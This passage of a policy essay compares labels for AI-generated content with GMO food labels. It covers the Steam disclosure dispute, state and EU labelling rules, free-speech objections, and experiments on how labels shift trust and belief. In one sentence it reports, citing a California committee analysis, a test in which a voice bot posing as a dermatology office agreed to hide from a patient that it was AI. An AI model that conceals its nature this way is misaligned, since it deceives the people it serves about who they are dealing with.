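The 83 per cent is almost identical to the support that earlier surveys found for labels on GMO food, and only slightly above the support for labels on food containing DNA. It has the same weakness, since "Made using AI" could describe a recipe that software invented or a camera that spots bruised apples on a conveyor belt, and 44 per cent of respondents thought AI-assisted food might be less safe to eat. But some respondents had concerns unrelated to safety. Forty per cent considered it unacceptable for a company to use AI in this way if somebody lost their job as a result, even if the food became cheaper. Evidence that the food is safe would not address that objection, just as it would not address a religious objection to GMOs.

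A dispute over AI labels on video games involved a similar comparison to food labels, though without mentioning GMOs. Since January 2024, Valve has required developers who sell on Steam, its online games store, to disclose AI-generated content, and it shows much of that disclosure to customers. This is the store's own rule, so it doesn't involve government-compelled speech. In November 2025, the cinematographer Matt Workman called on Steam to drop the label. Ayi Sánchez, an artist at Valve, replied that this was "like saying food products shouldn't have their ingredients list", according to GamesRadar+. Workman answered that badly labelled food can damage your health and art can't.

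An ingredients list is a poor match for what Sánchez wanted. It tells buyers what is in the food, so Workman could answer him by pointing to health. Sánchez then gave his real objections, that AI companies exploit other people's creative work and that the results are bad. His complaint about exploitation is about how a game was made, so a process label like the one on GMO food would have been a better comparison.

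Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games and its rival store, had agreed with Workman and mocked the principle. "We could have mandatory disclosures for what shampoo brand the developer uses," he wrote, as GAMINGbible (2026) reports. "Customers deserve to know lol." Sweeney was making the same point as Adler's complaint about the chicken breast, that if curiosity creates a duty, there is no limit to what sellers must disclose. Replying that customers care about AI and not about shampoo is weak because it relies only on popularity, and 80 per cent of Americans supported DNA labels. Sánchez has a better reply because he can say what is wrong with using AI, and no comparable objection applies to a developer's shampoo.

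Neither side has changed its position much. Sweeney has since complained that developers must wear a "Scarlet Letter of AI", as Koselke (2026) reports in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*. The composer Joris de Man maintains that gamers have a right to know, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). In November 2026, Valve said its reviewers check the disclosures before a game's release.

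### Where the comparison breaks down

Regulators considered GMO food safe, so campaigners for labels needed an argument that didn't depend on harm. No similar finding of safety covers AI content in general, and it's hard to see how one could, since the same software can produce a birthday song or a fake call from a kidnapped daughter. Supporters of AI labels can therefore appeal to harm far more easily, and they have less need to claim a separate right to know.

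In *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Villegas Bravo (2024) names two goals of disclosure, "viewer autonomy" and creating evidence for people enforcing their rights. By autonomy she means that viewers who know AI was involved can better check whether what they see is true. Leone used the term for shoppers acting on their own values about food, even when there was no factual error to catch.

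Conversation also differs from most GMO food, where the FDA could say with some plausibility that nothing material had changed. A sympathetic message from a friend differs from an identical message from a program because the friend's message is evidence that someone cares. People also behave differently when they think they are talking to a person. The California committee's analysis warns that users who see a chatbot as human-like may be less careful with personal information. It describes a test in which a company's voice bot, playing the part of a dermatology office, agreed to hide from a patient that it was AI. Knowing who is speaking seems material even on a strict reading of the word, so the case for AI-interaction disclosure doesn't depend on a general right to know how things are made.

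It is also unclear how much AI help should require disclosure. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* lists awkward cases, including an AI tool used on concept art that no player will see, a few snippets of AI-written code, and a marketing spreadsheet made with ChatGPT. Valve responded in January 2026 that efficiency tools such as coding assistants were not its focus. The rule concerns content that "ships with your game and is consumed by players", as quoted in Hitmarker's *Valve has relaxed its rules for disclosing generative AI use*.

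Valve's solution resembles USDA's exclusion of highly refined foods. AI-written code ends up in the game a customer buys, much as a modified beet ends up as sugar, but the customer can't tell the difference. Someone who objects to AI on principle would still want to know about the code.

European officials also face the difficulty of deciding which uses of AI need a label. A draft code of practice from March 2026, which Sekwenz analyses, proposed one icon for content made entirely by AI, apart from the human's prompt, and another for human work that AI had partly altered. Noise reduction, colour correction and automatic subtitles may need no visible notice. Sekwenz argues that the test should be whether AI materially changes what the content communicates. That test is sensible for preventing deception, but even a minor use of AI might matter to someone who cares how the content was made.

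### When the label falls on a speaker

Unlike a GMO label on a tin of soup, an AI-content label may apply to political or artistic expression, such as a campaigner's poster or a satirist's video. In *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, the free-speech group FIRE argues that governments may sometimes require factual disclosures in commercial speech to prevent consumer deception, but that this exception can't justify a blanket duty to disclose AI use. The bills it criticizes include a Washington bill that would require AI companies to embed a hidden marker in every image, video or recording their systems generate. A later version passed the state House by 56 votes to 37 in February 2026, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026).

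FIRE's account of the exception is a little too narrow. It cites country-of-origin labels on meat as an example of preventing deception, but the appeals court upheld those labels for other reasons. FIRE's objection that blanket rules aren't aimed at any particular problem is harder to dismiss, because a rule based purely on a right to know would have no such aim and would cover harmless content too. Rules that follow the right-to-know argument more closely are therefore more open to the objection that defeated Vermont's milk label in *Amestoy*.

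*Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a legislature's disclosure requirement can fail in court. Christopher Kohls, who makes AI parodies of politicians, challenged a California law against "materially deceptive" election content. The law allowed parody if it carried a disclaimer at least as large as any other text on screen, which the judge found would have filled Kohls's entire frame. He applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding First Amendment test, and blocked most of the law.

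Defenders reply that disclosure is a lighter burden than a ban. Wilson said her California bill "does not ban bots", and Sekwenz describes labelling as a compromise between free expression and protection from deception. The reply has some force, because a filmmaker who must add a small notice can still show the film. But a notice can spoil a parody, and FIRE would compare the label with existing laws on fraud and defamation, which do not burden honest speakers.

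The objection also applies more to some laws than to others. Utah's duty to answer applies to businesses dealing with customers and is close to the kind of disclosure the Supreme Court allowed in *Zauderer*. The 2026 AI Labeling Act puts its duties on AI companies and large platforms. Users wouldn't have to write the label, but it would still appear on whatever they publish.

### Human-made marks

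Creators who avoid AI can say so, as sellers of non-GMO food did. Since 2025, the Authors Guild has offered writers a "Human Authored" mark for books. Books can qualify even if the writer used AI for minor help such as spelling and grammar checks. Because the mark is voluntary, it does not compel anyone to speak, and readers who want human writing can look for it without waiting for Congress to extend a labelling bill to text.

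These marks are harder to check than non-GMO seals. A food company can keep its crops separate, document each step and test for modified DNA. A publisher has no comparable test for a manuscript. Villegas Bravo calls AI detection for text "notoriously inaccurate", and a writer's drafts are weaker evidence than a grain elevator's records. Lying can also be easier for a novelist, who may only have to tick a box, than for a food company, which has to deceive its suppliers and inspectors.

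## Whether labels mislead or stigmatise

Even an accurate label can leave people believing something false. Sunstein made this criticism of GMO labels, and critics of AI labels now make it too. It covers three different complaints. The first is the signalling effect, where people infer that a product is risky because the state requires a label on it. The second is stigma, where people rate labelled work lower than equally good unlabelled work. The third is that people may take "made by AI" to mean "false", and a missing label to mean "genuine". The evidence for signalling is the weakest of the three, at least for food.

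### Whether GMO labels alarm people

In *Might consumers interpret GMO labels as a warning label?*, Lusk (2014) describes two experiments he ran with Marco Costanigro, using about 200 people per group. In one, people chose between apples. Some saw labels saying that an apple contained GMOs, others saw labels saying that it didn't, and a control group saw nothing about GMOs but learned whether the apples had been ripened with ethylene, a natural plant hormone. In the other, people looked at a box of Cheerios with or without small print reading "partially produced with genetic engineering". Everyone then answered questions about GMO safety. People who had seen GMO labels were not consistently more worried than people who hadn't.

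The experiments could have missed a modest effect. With groups of 200, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.28 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, and by convention 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect. Several of the AI-label effects described below are smaller than 0.28.

The apple choices were less reassuring, because people would pay more than twice as much to avoid GMOs with a "contains" label as with a "does not contain" label. They would also pay about as much to avoid ethylene, which hardly anyone had ever objected to. Naming an unfamiliar process seems to have been enough to put people off, even though their stated worries about GMOs hadn't changed.

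Lusk and Costanigro also warned that no survey can imitate a real legal mandate. Vermont's Act 120 created such a mandate, and Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country before and after the labels appeared. They concluded that labelling had reduced opposition to GMO food by 19 per cent, the opposite of the effect implied by the signalling argument.

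That figure is shakier than it sounds. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher means more hostile:

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Vermont's average opposition score fell by 0.24 after the labels appeared, while the rest of the country's rose by 0.04, a relative drop of 0.28, or about 7 per cent. The 19 per cent figure comes from a model that lets each place follow its own trend. Vermont's opposition had been rising before the labels, so the later fall is larger when measured against that trend. But between the first survey and the last, opposition barely changed in Vermont or elsewhere, and much of the result depends on the peak in March 2016.

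The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters said by phone whether they supported GMOs in the food supply, while people elsewhere said online how worried they were about GMO food as a health hazard. Subtracting the initial difference between the groups corrects for this only if the two attitudes would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Kolodinsky and Lusk say that no campaigns accompanied the labels, because Vermont's legislature passed the law without a public vote. But leaders of the Vermont Right to Know coalition described a series of major campaigns after the law passed, in interviews for *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021). If those campaigns raised opposition and then wound down, opposition could have fallen without the labels reassuring anybody. The survey is decent evidence that the labels caused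 no lasting alarm, but much weaker evidence that they reassured people.

Adalja and colleagues used sales data because what people say in surveys can differ from what they buy. They compared cereal purchases in Vermont with those in a weighted blend of Maine counties where buying patterns had previously been similar. After Vermont's House passed its GMO labelling bill in May 2013, the market share of cereals with a voluntary non-GMO seal grew by about 1.6 percentage points more in Vermont than in the Maine blend. When compulsory labels took effect in July 2016, they detected no further change. Earlier studies, mostly surveys and laboratory experiments, had suggested that shoppers would pay over 40 per cent more for non-GMO food.

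Andrew Stevens, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues did find an effect. They studied soups from a company that had already put GMO labels on its cans nationwide, so shoppers in Vermont, Oregon and Washington saw the same cans. According to Grow's *The Food Label Effect*, the law caused sales of the soups in Vermont to fall by 5.9 per cent in July 2016, while sales of non-GMO products rose by 2.5 per cent and organic ones by 1.7 per cent. Those gains disappeared once the state law lapsed, and soup sales rose by 6 per cent between August 2016 and the end of 2017.

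The July drop was small and brief, and it must have come from the law and the attention it attracted, since the label was the same in all three states. It is the best evidence for a signalling effect on food, although shoppers may have noticed the label for the first time rather than taken it as a warning.

### Whether people mark down labelled AI work

The evidence of a penalty is stronger for AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who consistently placed less trust in people who admitted using AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and it was smaller but still present among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate. People lost even more trust when a third party exposed them, so a worker who expects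 to be found out may still lose less trust by disclosing first.

Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, found the same trade-off in a 1,500-person experiment on public health messages. Disclosing AI authorship at the start made the messages less credible, and readers retained 17 per cent less of the information, but the institution kept its reputation. Revealing it afterwards damaged trust in the source. The lost learning is a real harm, and it's hard to see why anyone would choose it on reflection, since even someone who objects to AI gains nothing by remembering less about their health.

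*AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes research that Han Chen, Shuaifang Liu and their co-authors published in the British Food Journal in 2026. People were less inclined to buy food when a label said that AI had generated the picture. They also thought the picture was less authentic, guessed that the seller had made less effort, and expected the food to taste worse. The negative effect was larger when the food carried a higher price premium. The experiments measured what people said they would buy in imagined scenarios, not what they ordered.

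It isn't necessarily irrational for diners to expect worse food when a menu's images are labelled as AI-generated, because a photograph, unlike an AI image, is at least some evidence that somebody once cooked the dish. Critics who call every such drop in expectations a stigma assume that the label carries no information about quality. That may be true for sugar from genetically modified beets, but not for a restaurant's menu.

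The penalty also doesn't appear everywhere. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Of those told it was by AI, 94.6 per cent believed the label. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made no detectable difference (an estimated 0.11 points compared with no label, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label didn't significantly change ratings of accuracy or willingness to share either.

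The word "expert" may have offset some distrust, and the researchers deliberately chose policies that few people had firm views on. But a plausible reason the results differ from Schilke and Reimann's is that readers can judge an argument by reading it, whereas people who trust a colleague or a restaurant rely on something they can't check on the spot. If that's right, AI labels should reduce trust most where people have to rely on the maker's word.

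Leaving the label off doesn't remove suspicion. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. Demand for the outlet's newsletter and the outlet's perceived quality were both about 10 percentage points lower among people who believed they had seen an AI image, even when the photograph was real. Labels modestly reduced this gap.

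### Prejudice or preference

Defenders of a right to know can reply that a lower valuation may be the purpose of the label. A collector can judge the paint correctly and still pay less for a forged Vermeer than for a real one, because it matters to the collector who painted it. If people care who made a picture, its price ought to fall when a label names a maker they value less.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, show that people who prefer human-made art often cannot act on that preference. They analysed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The 9,152 people who judged their own favourite were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Of the respondents most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent picked an AI-made favourite. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths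 of people had an AI-made favourite that they believed was human-made.

These results don't settle whether it would be prejudice to mark the pictures down after learning where they came from. The hostile respondents clearly didn't dislike how the pictures looked, but someone who values human effort can like an image and still feel cheated when they learn its origin.

Better evidence would separate beliefs about the product from feelings about the process. Researchers could let people taste the food or grade the essay without a label, tell them truthfully that the labelled version had scored just as well, and then measure how much of the discount remained. The part that disappeared would have been a mistake about quality, while the rest would be more likely to be a real preference, particularly if it came mainly from people who can say what they object to and who still spend their own money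 to avoid the process.

Another way to check whether a label misleads is to look at products where the process can't matter. Salt has no genes, so a shopper who pays extra for "non-GMO" sea salt has probably misunderstood something. The ethylene result suggests that misunderstanding also explains at least some of the aversion in Lusk's apple experiment. Most experiments on AI labels lack such a control, so they can measure a penalty but can't show whether people are mistaken to impose it.

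### Taking "made by AI" to mean "untrue"

People treat a process label as evidence of whether a claim is true, although it gives no information about that. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested this in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), using two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image. Some posts had process labels, others had harm-based labels, and a control group saw no label.

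In the first experiment, with 3,223 people, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, a "manipulated" label by 0.27 and a "false" label by 0.23. The second experiment, with 4,356 people, varied the wording more systematically. Labelling an image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, which was more than either statement did alone but no more than the sum of their separate effects. The plain "AI-generated" label had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with a post.

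Every image in those experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. In two survey experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels on AI images reduced belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Altay and Gilardi found that labels had the same effect on headlines because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text.

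In a Chinese experiment from 2026 with more disturbing results, researchers used ChatGPT to write eight science posts in the style of the social network Weibo, four accurate and four false, and showed them to 433 people. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. According to the researchers' model, it raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.71 points, which left labelled true and false posts almost equally credible.

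That result comes from eight posts on two topics, food safety and disease prevention, and it contradicts Wittenberg and colleagues, who found that labels made people more sceptical of misleading posts. If it were typical, AI labels would do more harm than good in science news. To explain it, the researchers suggest that false posts gained credibility because people in China view AI more favourably and may think of a machine as objective. They suggest that true posts lost credibility because people also see AI as cold and poor at explaining things. Each explanation is plausible, but together they could fit almost any result. The experiment needs repeating before anyone designs a law around it.

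### What a missing label implies

Labels also change how people see unlabelled items. Suppose that half of all items online are AI-made, that 60 per cent of those carry a label, and that no human-made items do. Out of 100 items, 50 are human-made, 30 are labelled AI and 20 are unlabelled AI. The chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made is therefore 20/70, or about 29 per cent.

In general, if a share *p* of items is AI-made and a share *r* of those carries a label, the chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made is *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*). It rises quickly as AI content becomes more common:

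| Share of all items that are AI-made | 30% of AI items labelled | 60% labelled | 90% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 29% |

Some increase in trust towards unlabelled content is correct after labelling begins, although critics sometimes treat any increase as an error. In the first example, an item had a 50 per cent chance of being AI-made before labelling, and an unlabelled item had a 29 per cent chance afterwards. People make a mistake only if they assume that unlabelled items are never AI-made.

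People who make deliberate fakes will avoid labels if they can. Suppose 5 of the 50 AI items are fakes and none is labelled. Fakes then make up 5 per cent of all items but 7 per cent of the unlabelled ones. A reader who is reassured by the lack of a label is therefore more likely than before labelling to be right that a person made the item, but also slightly more likely to be looking at a fake.

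The measured effect is small so far. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed Germans Instagram-style posts and found that labels reduced the perceived authenticity of AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labelled posts raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by roughly 0.05 standard deviations. More worryingly, in the American and European survey behind *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, people found false claims illustrated with human-made images more believable when other posts carried AI labels.

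Food shoppers similarly infer that food without a GMO label is not genetically modified. When researchers offered more than 1,300 Americans a choice of strawberries, apples and potatoes, introducing GMO labels increased demand for the unlabelled produce. In American supermarkets this inference is often wrong, because sugar from genetically modified beets can go unlabelled until 2028.

### Whether better labels would help

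*Process Labeling of Food* (2024), from the Council for Agricultural Science and Technology, recommends that labels saying a food "contains" or is "free of" some process should also state the scientific consensus on whether the process matters. This is close to the "no significant difference" disclaimer that Leone suggested. It suits GMO food, where there is a consensus to report, and shoppers with religious objections could still use the label. It wouldn't help much with AI, because a regulator couldn't honestly state that AI-generated news is as reliable as human-written news when that depends on the article.

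Explaining a labelling policy may also fail to correct what people infer from a missing label. Credibility warnings on some items make items without warnings more believable, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which this happened even after participants had heard how the policy worked.

Harm-based wording has no consistent advantage at reducing belief in misleading images. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, the "manipulated" label did significantly better than "AI-generated", but the "false" label didn't. In the second, a warning that the image "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations on average, while a statement that AI had generated it lowered belief by 0.18. Harm-based wording also requires somebody to decide which images are misleading, which is slower and more contentious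 than establishing that software made them. Such a warning would be unfair to the textbook publisher with an accurate AI picture of a bridge. Because the warning concerns truth, people may assume that a post without one is true, which is a worse mistake than assuming that a human made it.

Another proposal is to label fewer things, so that people don't get used to labels and stop noticing them. The recovery in Vermont's soup sales is consistent with such habituation, though shoppers may equally have learned that the label was nothing to worry about. However, cutting the labelled share from 60 to 30 per cent in the example above raises the chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made from 29 to 41 per cent. Labelling less could also make the remaining labels more stigmatising. When Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles, attributing them to AI reduced trust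 only if people thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human writing.

Fewer labels would work better if the rule covered nearly all of a category that viewers can recognise, such as realistic video of politicians. Viewers who knew the rule could then take a missing label on such a video as evidence that it was not AI-generated, without drawing any conclusion from an unlabelled birthday card.
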